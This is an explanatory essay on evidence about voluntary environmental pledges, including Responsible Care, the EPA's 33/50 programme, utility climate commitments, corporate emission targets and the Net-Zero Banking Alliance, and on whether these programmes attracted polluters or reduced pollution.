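To measure pollution, King and Lenox added up each plant's releases of 246 chemicals, weighted by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit in each narrow sector and year. A plant's relative emissions were the gap between its actual and expected figures, and a firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. This method doesn't penalise a firm for making a product that is dirty to produce, which they measured separately as emissions per employee in the firm's sectors. To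 measure how well known each company was, they asked 25 to 35 business students whether they recognised its name or brands.

All the predictions held in 1990. The table converts King and Lenox's estimates into approximate probabilities. It starts with a firm that is average on every characteristic and changes one characteristic at a time. A standard deviation measures how much firms typically differ from the average.

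| Firm | Estimated chance of membership in 1990 |
|---|---|
| Average in every respect, with about 140 employees | 3% |
| Makes only chemicals | 4% |
| Relative emissions one standard deviation higher | 5% |
| Sectors one standard deviation dirtier | 9% |
| About 1,080 employees | 9% |
| Half the students recognise it, instead of 4% | 10% |

Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, but a firm's sector mattered considerably more than how dirty it was compared with others in that sector. Only the comparison within a sector is evidence of adverse selection in the strict sense, because even a very careful company can make a dangerous product. This adverse selection was modest, and the typical member was a large company in a dirty sector.

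The largest firms probably had a different reason for joining. King and Lenox argue that a company such as DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it gains from improving that reputation even if others free-ride. Lenox counts DuPont and Dow among the programme's leaders and finds that the free riders tended to be small firms or firms with little production in chemicals. He suspects critics would hardly have noticed these free riders' absence.

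Members may also have looked dirtier than they were. King and Lenox acknowledge that members might have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms. Members might also have needed fewer workers to make the same amount, in which case using the number of employees to measure plant size would have made their expected pollution too low.

Most members had joined the association before the codes existed, so the pattern in 1990 doesn't show that the codes attracted polluters. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, because they knew they were accepting the codes. They too had higher relative emissions and came from dirtier sectors than the firms that stayed out, although the link with relative emissions was weaker than in 1990. But the firms that left in those years were also dirtier than non-members. King and Lenox therefore found no sign that polluters were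 rushing to join or that clean firms were leaving to protect their reputations.

### Whether members improved

Some researchers expected peer pressure, new professional norms and shared know-how to improve members' conduct even without penalties, while others expected moral hazard.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox found that members' relative emissions improved more slowly than non-members', after allowing for differences in size, sector, visibility and starting level of pollution. The gap was small, at about a twentieth of a standard deviation each year, and the statistical model explained less than 7% of the variation in firms' improvement.

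King and Lenox also compared how fast total emissions fell before and after 1990. After the programme began, the annual reduction grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. They suggest that Responsible Care may have helped outsiders more than members by drawing critics' attention to firms without the label. That is possible, but any other new pressure on non-members around 1990 would have produced the same figures.

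When King and Lenox instead compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. This method, known as fixed effects, controls for any lasting difference between firms, including unmeasured ones. But it can estimate the effect of membership only from firms that changed status, and few did. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger object that it could easily have missed an effect. They also question data that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size, since a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. King and Lenox's results give no sign that Responsible Care reduced pollution, but they are only weak evidence that it did harm.

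### Separating selection from the effect of joining

Members might improve slowly because membership made them complacent, or because firms joined when they found pollution hard to reduce. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as firm size, but not for unrecorded ones, such as ageing equipment.

One solution is an instrumental variable, or instrument, which changes a firm's chance of joining but has no other connection with its pollution. Suppose two groups of plants are alike except that the owners of one group belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. In that group, 90% of plants later take part in the programme, compared with 10% in the other, and average pollution is 8% higher. If earlier membership affects pollution only through Responsible Care, the 80-point difference in participation caused the 8% difference in pollution. Moving from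 no participation to full participation would therefore raise pollution by 8 ÷ 0.8, or 10%. Because the calculation compares plants by their owners' earlier membership, it isn't distorted if firms with old equipment were more likely to join later.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) applied this approach to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. For the full sample, their instruments were whether the firm belonged to the association before the programme began and the level of participation in its part of the industry. For firms with several plants, they also used the characteristics of the firm's other plants. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, Responsible Care becomes cheaper or more useful for the whole company, so Dow is more likely to take part. But the pressure in New Jersey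 gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution at a plant in Louisiana.

A study of Responsible Care found that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants studied was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline. Participation also raised pollution intensity, which takes account of a plant's size, by 15.1%.

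These results depend on the instruments having no other link to pollution, and there are reasons to doubt that. Firms whose processes were hard to clean up had more to fear from regulation, so they may have been keener to join a lobbying group. Earlier membership would then be associated with high pollution for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care, and using it as an instrument would bring back the self-selection it was meant to remove. The instrument based on a firm's other plants assumes that a cleaner process developed in New Jersey doesn't make it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana, which is false if companies share such improvements among their plants.

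In the early version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested whether their instruments produced consistent estimates and found no conflict. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because instruments that share a flaw can also produce consistent estimates. The researchers note that no test can prove an instrument valid.

The estimate in the early version, which covered 2,735 plants, depended heavily on the method. When estimated without instrumental variables, pollution per employee was roughly a quarter higher at participating plants than at similar non-participants. With instrumental variables, the difference fell to about 5%, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Most of the original gap therefore seems to have come from self-selection, because firms that had difficulty cutting pollution were more likely to be in the programme. The published estimate of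 15.9% is about three times the early version's 5%, so it is less certain than it looks. Neither version found that joining reduced the average plant's pollution.

In the early version, joining tended to raise pollution more at cleaner plants, while some of the dirtiest plants improved, perhaps because they had more to learn from other members. Only about 1% of participating plants clearly reduced their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that regulators may have watched members less closely, or that companies may have treated membership as a substitute for cutting pollution, but their study wasn't designed to test either explanation.

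All these results concern pollution, which is only part of what the codes covered. Because the programme was a response to Bhopal, plant managers may have given priority to preventing accidents. Major accidents are too rare to show whether members got better at preventing them, so the programme may have made plants safer even if it failed on pollution.

### The threat of expulsion

If membership attracts polluters because it gives them cover, an association could discourage them by expelling members that break the rules. Lenox and Jennifer Nash examined this possibility in *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection* (2003), which compared four trade association programmes, including Responsible Care, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries.

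As Lenox summarises the results, more polluting firms tended to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that didn't comply. Even rare expulsions could help prevent adverse selection, because a firm that expects to fail the requirements gains little from joining if it is likely to lose the label later, perhaps in public.

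Lenox presents the role of expulsion as speculation, and four programmes are too few to rule out other explanations. Good membership could be a cause of expulsions as well as a result of them. An association whose members are mostly clean loses little by expelling the occasional offender, whereas one that depends on polluters for fees and lobbying strength has good reason to keep them.

King and Lenox doubt that a trade association can enforce a code on its own. They suggest that outsiders with access to good information, such as a regulator, an independent certifier or the press, may have to judge members and impose penalties. Even these outsiders would find it harder to judge firms in most industries than in chemicals, where the law already required firms to publish their emissions.

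### What outside audits changed

The association moved slowly towards outside checks. In 1996 it introduced voluntary peer reviews, which assessed whether a company had suitable management systems but did not cover its emissions or compliance with the law. In 2002 it announced compulsory audits by accredited independent firms. The audits began in 2005, and every member had to complete them by the end of 2007 and renew its certification every three years.

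One reason for the change was that the codes no longer set members apart. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Research may also have contributed. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), Andrew King says that, according to a federal government report, his work with Lenox had a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

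A preliminary draft by Vidovic and colleagues found little evidence that the audits reduced pollution. The researchers followed 935 plants from 1996 to 2010, 409 of which belonged to members, and compared how air emissions changed after 2005 at members' and non-members' plants. Emissions fell in both groups, and members' plants emitted more throughout. In one calculation, certified plants appeared to have made larger cuts, but the result was only weakly significant and disappeared when the researchers measured proportional changes instead of pounds. Correcting for self-selection made little difference.

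There were signs that members' emissions fell faster in 2009 and 2010, so the audits may have taken several years to have an effect. But those years followed a financial crisis, and the study did not directly measure how much each plant produced. If the recession reduced output more at members' plants, their emissions would have fallen faster even without the audits.

The weak results may be due to what the audits checked. To be certified, a company had to have a management system and show progress towards better performance, but it didn't have to cut its emissions to any particular level. An auditor could therefore approve a company whose plants still polluted more than comparable plants elsewhere.

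Audits might also have driven out firms that had joined to deflect criticism. Vidovic and colleagues couldn't test this because they excluded plants that moved into or out of the programme, to keep their two groups separate. After 2005 they also counted only certified firms as members. A company that left to avoid an audit would have been dropped from the comparison.

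## The US government's 33/50 toxics programme

The EPA invited each company to join its 33/50 programme by writing to the chief executive, who could accept or ignore the invitation. Most members of Responsible Care, in contrast, never made a separate decision to join it. The 33/50 programme ran from 1991 to 1995 and covered 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. It aimed to cut the amount that American plants released or sent away for treatment and disposal to 33% below the 1988 level by 1992 and 50% below it by 1995.

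These were national targets. Each firm set its own goal, and some made only general promises. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, point out that the EPA had no penalty for firms that refused to join or later dropped out. Participants received certificates, a mention in the agency's reports and a chance to share information about cutting pollution. The EPA said that joining would not affect how it enforced the law.

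Some companies had begun to cut their releases before the programme existed, once the Toxics Release Inventory made the figures public. *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, a 1994 article by the economists Seema Arora and Timothy Cason in the magazine *Resources*, describes how companies responded to the publicity. Monsanto learned from the first reports that it was one of the largest polluters, and promised to cut its toxic air releases by 90% by the end of 1992. Citizens' groups paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement naming the ten largest corporate polluters of land, water and air, and firms that featured prominently in it went straight to the EPA with promises to improve.

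### Invitations and refusals

The EPA first invited the companies with the largest releases, then invited the rest over the next three years. The EPA (1999) published the results of each round in its final record of the programme, so readers can count refusals as well as acceptances.

| Invitation sent | Firms invited | Firms that joined | Share that joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1991 | 509 | 328 | 64% |
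| July 1991 | 4,534 | 819 | 18% |
| July 1992 | 940 | 60 | 6% |
| January 1993 | 818 | 40 | 5% |
| January 1994 | 754 | 40 | 5% |
| Total | 7,555 | 1,287 | 17% |

The EPA never contacted another 2,612 eligible firms, but seven of them joined anyway, bringing the number of participants to 1,294. In all, 6,268 firms received an invitation but did not join. Prakash's figures implied about 8,700 firms that did not join, probably because they included firms the EPA never contacted.

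The first firms invited were the largest polluters and also received the most follow-up from EPA staff after the letters went out, so either could explain the steep fall in acceptance after the first round. Arora and Cason found that the intensity of the EPA's contact with firms made a significant difference.

Comparing firms that the EPA approached in the same round partly separates the two causes. In both rounds, firms that joined had released about twice as much of the chemicals, on average, as firms that refused. In the first round, the 1988 averages were about 2.5 million pounds for firms that joined and about 1 million for firms that refused. In the second round, the averages were about 134,000 and 69,000 pounds.

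Heavy polluters were more likely to join, so the 13% of eligible firms that participated had produced 62% of the releases in 1988. The 181 large firms that refused in the first round accounted for another 12%. The 2,512 firms invited after 1991 together accounted for only 3%, so the EPA lost little when nearly all of them stayed out.

### Size, releases and closeness to consumers

Studies of the programme agree that larger firms were more likely to join. Arora and Cason (1995), in *An Experiment in Voluntary Environmental Regulation*, found that large firms with substantial toxic releases, in industries where many firms competed, were the most likely to join. They confirmed the pattern for size and releases in *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?* (1996). Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied 325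 manufacturers that the EPA had invited in 1991. Participants averaged about 34,000 employees, compared with about 5,000 for non-participants.

Joining was not necessarily expensive for firms with high total releases. Arora and Cason also looked at releases per dollar of sales, and found that in some circumstances firms with a high figure were less likely to join. They suggest that switching to other chemicals and processes would have cost these firms more relative to their income. This is some evidence that firms stayed out when joining would have been expensive, even though the participants were mostly heavy polluters.

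The studies disagree about whether firms joined to impress consumers. Arora and Cason found more participation in industries that spent heavily on advertising, which they used as a measure of contact with consumers. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999), a study of the chemical industry, concluded that public recognition was a strong incentive. But Innes and Sam found no significant difference between firms that sold directly to consumers and firms that didn't. *The Appeal of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Videras and Alberini, 2000), a University of Colorado working paper about large manufacturers, also found no significant difference.

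Videras and Alberini think their result may differ from Khanna and Damon's because the two studies covered different years. Khanna and Damon studied 1991 to 1993, when a firm could still gain publicity from joining something new. Videras and Alberini studied 1993 to 1995, when the programme's success seemed assured and firms may have cared more about technical advice. The choice of industry is a less likely explanation, because Videras and Alberini still found no effect when they looked only at chemical companies.

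But the period can't explain Innes and Sam's result, because they studied decisions made in 1991. They attribute the difference to including motives that earlier studies had left out, such as fear of boycotts and of enforcement. A company that sells to the public is also easier to boycott, so researchers who measure only closeness to consumers could mistake one motive for the other.

### Liability, enforcement and pressure groups

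Khanna and Damon found that chemical firms also joined to avoid the costs of liability and mandatory regulation. Part of their evidence was that firms were more likely to participate if they were potentially responsible for Superfund sites, polluted places that the federal government requires the responsible companies to clean up. Videras and Alberini found the same among large manufacturers in several industries.

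Innes and Sam also found a link with Superfund sites but interpret it differently. They argue that firms in trouble with regulators had the most to gain if joining brought gentler treatment. Among their participants, 42% had faced an enforcement action under the Clean Air Act in 1989 or 1990, compared with 10% of non-participants. After adjusting for size and other differences, they estimate that a recent enforcement action raised a firm's chance of joining by 12 percentage points, from an average of about 50%. They found no sign that firms were more likely to join in states where polluters had to pay for damage even if they had not been negligent, which counts against liability as a motive and in favour of enforcement.

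Arora and Cason, by contrast, found that past fines under the Clean Air Act made no difference, perhaps because of how they measured enforcement. In Innes and Sam's data, whether a firm had faced any recent enforcement action mattered, but the number of actions did not, so a measure based on the size of fines could easily miss the effect.

The evidence that firms joined to forestall regulation is weaker. Innes and Sam reasoned that stricter rules were more likely in states where the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, had more members, and found that firms with plants in those states were more likely to join. But the link appeared only after they adjusted for other differences. Before adjustment, participants operated in states with slightly fewer members per head. Vidovic and Khanna also cite a study of individual plants that found less participation where the Sierra Club was stronger.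 One possible reason is that strong local groups make it riskier for a company to promise a cut and then fall short.

The boycott result is also tentative. Innes and Sam counted a firm as exposed if anyone in its industry made a product that campaigners were boycotting. By this measure, 38% of participants and 25% of non-participants were exposed. The difference remained significant, by a loose standard, only in their most detailed analysis, and none of the firms they studied had faced a boycott itself.

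### Whether members had fewer inspections

If Innes and Sam are right about enforcement, 33/50 gave participants, and only participants, a benefit that the EPA said did not exist. They tested this with inspection records for 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995. In an average year before the programme took effect, inspectors visited 32% of participants' plants and 25% of non-participants'. In the later years, the figures were 30% and 28%.

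After adjusting for releases, size and local conditions, Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995 a participant's plant had 37% fewer inspections than it would otherwise have had and was 44% less likely to face an enforcement action. Enforcement was becoming stricter during this period, and participants' plants faced more enforcement actions than before, but the increase was smaller than at other plants.

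Arora and Cason had earlier looked for favourable treatment and found none. They examined 1993 fines under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a law on dangerous chemicals. Of the 23 companies fined, 8 were in 33/50, and those 8 received the highest fines. But the data cover only one year and one law, and large companies are likely to incur larger fines whether or not they join a voluntary programme. Innes and Sam's evidence is stronger because they compared the same plants over several years and adjusted for size, although it covers only air pollution.

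Such a benefit encourages adverse selection because it is most valuable to firms with violations that an inspector could find. The EPA might still have gained from offering it if those firms then reduced their pollution.

### Comparison with Green Lights and WasteWi$e

A study of a single programme can't show whether its members would join any pledge or liked something about that one. Videras and Alberini therefore compared the decisions of 218 manufacturers from the Standard & Poor's 500, an index of large American companies, about joining 33/50 and two other EPA programmes, Green Lights and WasteWi$e. Green Lights members agreed to install efficient lighting wherever it would earn a good rate of return. WasteWi$e members set goals for reducing ordinary waste, such as office paper and packaging. The law regulated the 33/50 chemicals strictly but put little pressure on firms over lighting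 or office waste.

| | 33/50 | Green Lights | WasteWi$e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the firms taking part | 56% | 31% | 34% |
| Firm publishes an environmental report | More likely to join | More likely to join | More likely to join |
| Managers' pay depends on environmental performance | More likely to join | No clear difference | Less likely to join |
| Firm makes consumer goods | No clear difference | More likely, but only in simpler analyses | More likely to join |

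Firms that published environmental reports were more likely to join each of the three programmes, and no other trait was significantly linked to all three in every analysis that included it. Videras and Alberini estimate that publishing a report made an average firm 23% more likely to join WasteWi$e and 29% more likely to join Green Lights. Larger firms were also more likely to join each programme, but for 33/50 and Green Lights the effect of size faded once the researchers accounted for reports and other company practices.

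Firms with more Superfund sites and more orders to clean up hazardous waste were more likely to join 33/50, while past air-pollution fines were unrelated to joining Green Lights. A company with a poor record may publish a report and join a programme for the same reason, to reassure investors and the public. Some firms may also have started publishing reports because they had joined and had results to announce. Videras and Alberini could not rule this out because they found no suitable instrumental variable.

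Companies that tied managers' pay to environmental results tended to join 33/50, which dealt with serious pollution, and to avoid WasteWi$e, which dealt with office waste. This suggests that firms judged each programme on its merits. EPA officials told the researchers that the agency did not treat participation in itself as a sign of good performance, so managers may have seen little point in joining WasteWi$e.

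WasteWi$e also asked very little of its members after they joined. *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs* (Delmas and Keller, 2005) reports that only about 20% of members sent the EPA their results in 1999, although the programme expected every member to report annually. Members could advertise their participation whether or not they reported, and the EPA had not removed anyone for failing to report.

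### Cuts made before the programme began

The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early. But the targets measured reductions from 1988, and the EPA sent the first invitations in March 1991. By the end of 1990, releases had already fallen by 15%, almost half of what the first target required. By the end of 1991, when most participants had belonged for no more than a few months, releases had fallen by 32%.

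| | Change in releases, 1988–1990 | Change in releases, 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | −20% | −55% |
| Non-participants | −7% | −36% |

The firms that later joined were already cutting their toxic releases faster than the rest. A typical participant that promised a 33% reduction from 1988 levels had achieved more than half of it before the programme existed. Participants reduced their releases by 597 million pounds between 1988 and 1995, and 191 million pounds of that reduction came before 1991.

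In Innes and Sam's sample, future participants had reduced their releases by 18.5% before the programme and non-participants by 35.5%, the reverse of the national pattern. The results probably differ because Innes and Sam studied a few hundred listed manufacturers and weighted each chemical by its toxicity, while the EPA added up the pounds released by every eligible firm. Innes and Sam's statistical analysis also did not support the idea that firms with large earlier cuts were more likely to join, so the national figures don't prove that firms joined to take credit for old cuts.

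Arora and Cason argue that the programme must have had some effect because the pattern of releases changed when it began. In their figures, releases of the 17 chemicals fell more slowly than releases of other reported chemicals from 1988 to 1990 (16% against 24%), then much faster the next year (21% against 8%). The EPA's later figures, which leave out chemicals whose reporting rules had changed, show almost no gap before the programme but still show a large one afterwards. Between 1990 and 1995, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 47%, and releases of the others fell by 25%.

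An international treaty to protect the ozone layer accounts for part of this gap, because it required countries to phase out two of the 17 chemicals. Releases of one of them, the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, fell by 88%. But according to the EPA, releases of the other 15 chemicals also halved between 1988 and 1995.

Estimates of how much joining reduced releases vary widely. Khanna and Damon estimated a reduction of less than 19%, while Innes and Sam estimated a reduction of more than 45% of participants' earlier releases, mostly in 1992. Vidovic and Khanna found no effect among the 2,034 plants they studied.

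The choice of comparison explains some of this. Vidovic and Khanna compared plants that had made their own commitment with other plants owned by participating companies. If a company joined and then made cuts at all its plants, this method would show no difference between them. Bi and Khanna's *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participants' releases fell significantly faster, especially when it used data on which plants had joined. Vidovic and Khanna say an earlier version of that research also included plants whose owners had stayed out.

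The average may also hide opposite responses. Zhang and Khanna (2020), in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement*, argue that joining protects a firm from criticism only while its pollution is fairly low, and that heavy polluters that join are accused of hypocrisy and so have to make real cuts. Among plants that joined in 1991, they estimate that joining reduced releases by 55% at the heavier polluters but more than doubled them at the lighter ones. The increase at lighter polluters disappeared when they included plants that joined later, so the evidence for harm is weaker than the evidence that heavy polluters improved.

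The EPA's own figures show that some participants did not cut their releases. Of the 779 firms whose pledges the agency could check against their 1988 releases, 593 kept them and 186 did not. As a group, those 186 firms released slightly more in 1995 than in 1990. The agency could not check the pledges of another 515 participants in this way.

### Participants and non-participants across programmes

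Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined nine studies from 1999 to 2007 of voluntary environmental programmes, covering more than 30,000 firms. According to Environmental Protection's *Study*, a trade-press summary of their 2008 paper, non-participants improved their environmental performance by 7.7% more than participants. Non-participants did 24% better than members of programmes that let firms monitor themselves. Darnall blames weak goals and the lack of outside checks, which allow some firms to take credit for joining without doing the work.

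The comparison can't show that joining made firms worse, because self-selection could produce the same gap, as it may have done in Responsible Care. A programme may also have led non-participants to improve. Arora and Cason suggest that 33/50 helped non-participants by making safer substitutes easier to obtain, and in Innes and Sam's figures, enforcement rose faster for non-participants. Either effect would make a programme's members look worse compared with non-participants, even if the programme reduced pollution overall.

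The 24% gap also does not show what outside monitoring would achieve. Firms that expect to pass independent checks may choose programmes that have them, while firms with more to hide may choose programmes that don't. To measure the effect of monitoring, researchers would have to follow the same firms before and after a programme introduced it, as Vidovic and colleagues did for Responsible Care.

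## Climate pledges by utilities, listed companies and banks

Climate pledges offer evidence on whether firms join a pledge, when they join, and whether they later leave. American electric utilities joined one programme in two waves, about 2,000 listed companies set emission targets while most others did not, and nearly 150 banks joined an alliance that closed four years later.

### Early and late joiners among American utilities

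In 1993 President Clinton promised to bring US greenhouse gas emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000. His administration was also considering limits on emissions, with credits that companies could trade. Electric utilities were among the largest emitters and wanted to avoid them, so their trade associations and the Department of Energy set up the Climate Challenge programme. Each member signed its own agreement with the department, chose its own target for 2000, reported its progress every year and could leave at any time without penalty. The department told utilities that a successful voluntary effort might make legislation unnecessary, and that their cuts might earn credit towards any future limits.

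*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) covers 132 investor-owned utilities that produced 61% of the country's electricity between 1995 and 2000. Of these, 62 helped to negotiate the programme's terms and joined early, at a public ceremony in March 1995 attended by senior officials. Another 21 joined between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998, and 49 stayed out.

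The table converts Delmas and Montes-Sancho's estimates into odds. A figure of 2 means the trait doubled the odds of joining rather than staying out.

| Trait of the utility | Odds of joining early | Odds of joining late |
|---|---|---|
| State's members of Congress one standard deviation more favourable to environmental laws | 1.4 | No clear difference |
| Belongs to the main trade association | 2.4 | No clear difference |
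| One of the four largest sellers in its state | 2.8 | No clear difference |
| Spending on air-pollution equipment one standard deviation higher | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| One more subsidiary | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Political pressure, ties to the trade association and visibility predicted which utilities joined early, but not which joined late. So the utilities with most to fear from regulation seem to have moved first, while there was still time to prevent it. Innes and Sam linked the strength of the Sierra Club to participation in 33/50, but Delmas and Montes-Sancho found no such link among the utilities. They suggest that the utilities were trying to influence lawmakers, not environmental groups.

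Late joiners had spent less on pollution equipment than either early joiners or holdouts, which looks like adverse selection. By then, staying out had become embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a non-profit group named Virginia Power one of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. A late joiner could also assume that the programme would succeed without much effort from it. In October 1996 the department announced that members had promised almost half of the cuts the United States had pledged internationally. But the evidence on late joiners comes from only 21 firms, and much of the equipment removes soot and sulphur, not carbon dioxide.

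Delmas and Montes-Sancho then compared how much carbon dioxide the utilities emitted per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000. Participants as a whole did not differ significantly from non-participants. Early joiners emitted significantly less per unit than non-participants, but late joiners did not. Delmas and Montes-Sancho conclude that early joiners made real changes and that late joiners mostly cooperated in name only.

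The size of the early joiners' improvement is unclear. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put it at 14.1%, but in their worked example an early joiner's emissions fall 70%, from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour. Self-selection may also explain part of the result, because the analysis compares utilities' emissions during the programme rather than how much they changed from before it began. It adjusts for the share of electricity from fossil fuels but not for the type of fuel, and coal produces about twice as much carbon dioxide as gas. If utilities in states with greener politicians burned more gas and less coal, they would have had lower emissions even without the programme.

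The EPA has often recruited well-known companies first, in the hope that others would follow. In Climate Challenge others did follow, but there is no sign that the later joiners cut their emissions. The early joiners may have tolerated this because a long list of members helped persuade the government that it didn't need to regulate. The date of a signature is therefore worth checking when judging a pledge by its membership, including the White House AI commitments of 2023, which companies also joined in waves.

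### Which listed companies set emission targets

Companies can also promise to cut emissions without any agreement with a government. *Firm Commitments* (Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021) examined 17,385 listed companies in 66 countries from 2011 to 2019. Of these, 1,957 had reported a target to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data from companies. Some of the same companies were among the 455 that had joined the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks whether a company's target is consistent with climate science.

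After adjusting for size, finances and industry, Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies with lower emissions than their peers were more likely to commit. Without those adjustments, companies with CDP targets emitted more on average than those without, but they were also larger. When Bolton and Kacperczyk compared each company with itself over time, emissions one standard deviation higher went with a 25% lower likelihood of a CDP commitment. That effect is modest, because one standard deviation across the whole sample is roughly a nineteen-fold difference in emissions. A doubling of a company's emissions would go with a likelihood only about 6% lower.

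High emissions alone don't keep an industry from setting targets. Oil and gas companies and utilities are both heavy emitters, but in an average year only about 10% of oil and gas companies had a CDP target, compared with 49% of multi-utilities, which supply more than one service, such as electricity and gas. Bolton and Kacperczyk write that the campaigns met more resistance from the companies that most need to cut emissions. This holds best when companies are compared with similar ones, since many of the world's large emitters did set targets.

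Responsible Care showed the opposite pattern within sectors, perhaps because its codes set no numerical targets, so a heavily polluting firm could sign without spending much. An emissions target has a number and a date, and meeting it costs more for companies with more to cut. These companies look like the high-cost holdout in the five-firm example.

Evidence from Europe supports this reading. High emissions made companies in North America and Asia less likely to commit, but had no significant effect in Europe, where an emissions trading system already required many large emitters to pay for their pollution. A company that has to pay for its emissions anyway gives up less by pledging to cut them. Bolton and Kacperczyk mention the trading system as a possible explanation, along with Europe's longer history of socially responsible investment.

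Companies were also more likely to commit under pressure from others, both when more of their industry had already committed and when more financial analysts followed them. They were more likely to set targets after their government announced its intentions for the 2015 Paris climate agreement, but less likely once those intentions became formal national commitments. Bolton and Kacperczyk suggest that companies then felt less need to act themselves.

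### Weak targets and total emissions

High emitters that did commit tended to promise slower annual cuts and were less likely to strengthen their targets later. Some companies promised only to reduce emissions per unit of sales, which allows total emissions to rise if sales grow faster. The average target rose from a cut of 18.5% in 2011 to 30.5% in 2019, but the time allowed grew from about 5 years to more than 11, so the average annual cut fell from about 3.7 percentage points to less than 2.8.

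Companies, especially heavy emitters, also tended to measure their cuts from a year when their emissions were unusually high. Suppose a company normally emits 100 units but emitted 120 in one year. If it promises a 20% cut from that year's level, it can still emit 96 units, only 4% below normal.

Bolton and Kacperczyk conclude that companies cut their emissions further after committing, but their results depend on the method. Companies with SBTi commitments had lower emissions the following year than others in their industry. When the researchers compared each company with itself, the reduction was no longer statistically significant, although they did find a reduction when they separately compared the four years before and after a commitment. The reductions were larger at companies whose emissions were already low.

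The effect on the total emissions of all listed companies was small, and the published version of *Firm Commitments* reaches the same conclusion. To see why, suppose two holdouts produce 70 of an industry's 100 units of emissions and eight signatories produce the other 30. If every signatory cuts its emissions by a fifth, the total falls by only 6%. A 9% rise in the holdouts' emissions would cancel that reduction.

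Many signatories also fell behind on their targets. *Decarbonization Commitments* (Kacperczyk, 2025) cites calculations from 2021 data showing that 72% of companies with targets had cut their direct emissions too slowly over the previous ten years to be on schedule. Over the previous three years the figure was 56%, so performance may have been improving.

Missing a target rarely brought consequences. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2023) examined 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020 and found that 88 had missed their targets and another 320 targets had disappeared without a reported result. The media covered only three of the 88 failures. With so little penalty for failure, it is puzzling that high emitters didn't pledge more readily. They may have expected closer scrutiny than most companies received, or seen little to gain from a promise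 that few people would believe.

### The rise and fall of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Banks affect emissions mainly through the companies they finance. The United Nations convened the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in April 2021 for banks willing to align their lending and investments with net-zero emissions by 2050. It began with 43 banks (Trellis, *Watch for these signs on whether banks remain serious about net zero*) and had nearly 150 at its peak (AFP, *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations*, 2025).

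Several of the largest American banks, including JPMorgan and Bank of America, reportedly threatened to quit the Net Zero Banking Alliance in 2022, long before they left, over plans to enforce the target more strictly. The alliance then made clear that it would add no requirements, according to GTR's *Six big US banks pull out of Net Zero Banking Alliance*. The banks stayed, so they were apparently willing to accept the existing terms.

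Banks also faced growing political pressure. Attorneys general from 19 mostly Republican states opened an investigation, according to AllSides' *Several Major U.S. Banks Exit Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (2025). Republican lawmakers warned that membership could violate antitrust law, especially if it reduced lending to fossil fuel companies. The six largest US banks all left the alliance within about two months of Donald Trump's election win in November 2024.

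Reuters (2025) reported that Goldman Sachs left first and the next four soon followed. The table lists the banks in the order Reuters named them, with JPMorgan last.

| Bank | Departure | What it said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 6 December 2024 | Gave no explicit reason, but said it could meet its climate goals itself |
| Wells Fargo | Later in December | Confirmed its departure |
| Citigroup | After Wells Fargo | Had made progress on its own goals and would work with a partner organisation |
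| Bank of America | After Wells Fargo | Would continue to work with clients |
| Morgan Stanley | By 6 January 2025 | Did not answer GTR's request for comment |
| JPMorgan | 7 January 2025 | Gave no reason, but said it was focused on "pragmatic solutions" |

None of these statements gave politics or the cost of membership as a reason. But on 31 December the head of the alliance's secretariat wrote to members about the difficult political environment and predicted more American departures, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Major US banks exit net-zero alliance*. The members' combined assets fell from $74 trillion to $61 trillion between November and 8 January.

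ESG Dive (2025) reported that the departures spread from the United States to Canada, and the alliance also lost large British and Japanese members. It softened the language of its climate goals in 2025, according to Chronicle India's *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025), but banks continued to leave. UNEP FI (2025), the UN finance programme that hosted the alliance, reported that the steering group asked members on 27 August to vote on replacing it with a set of guidelines. The remaining members agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October.

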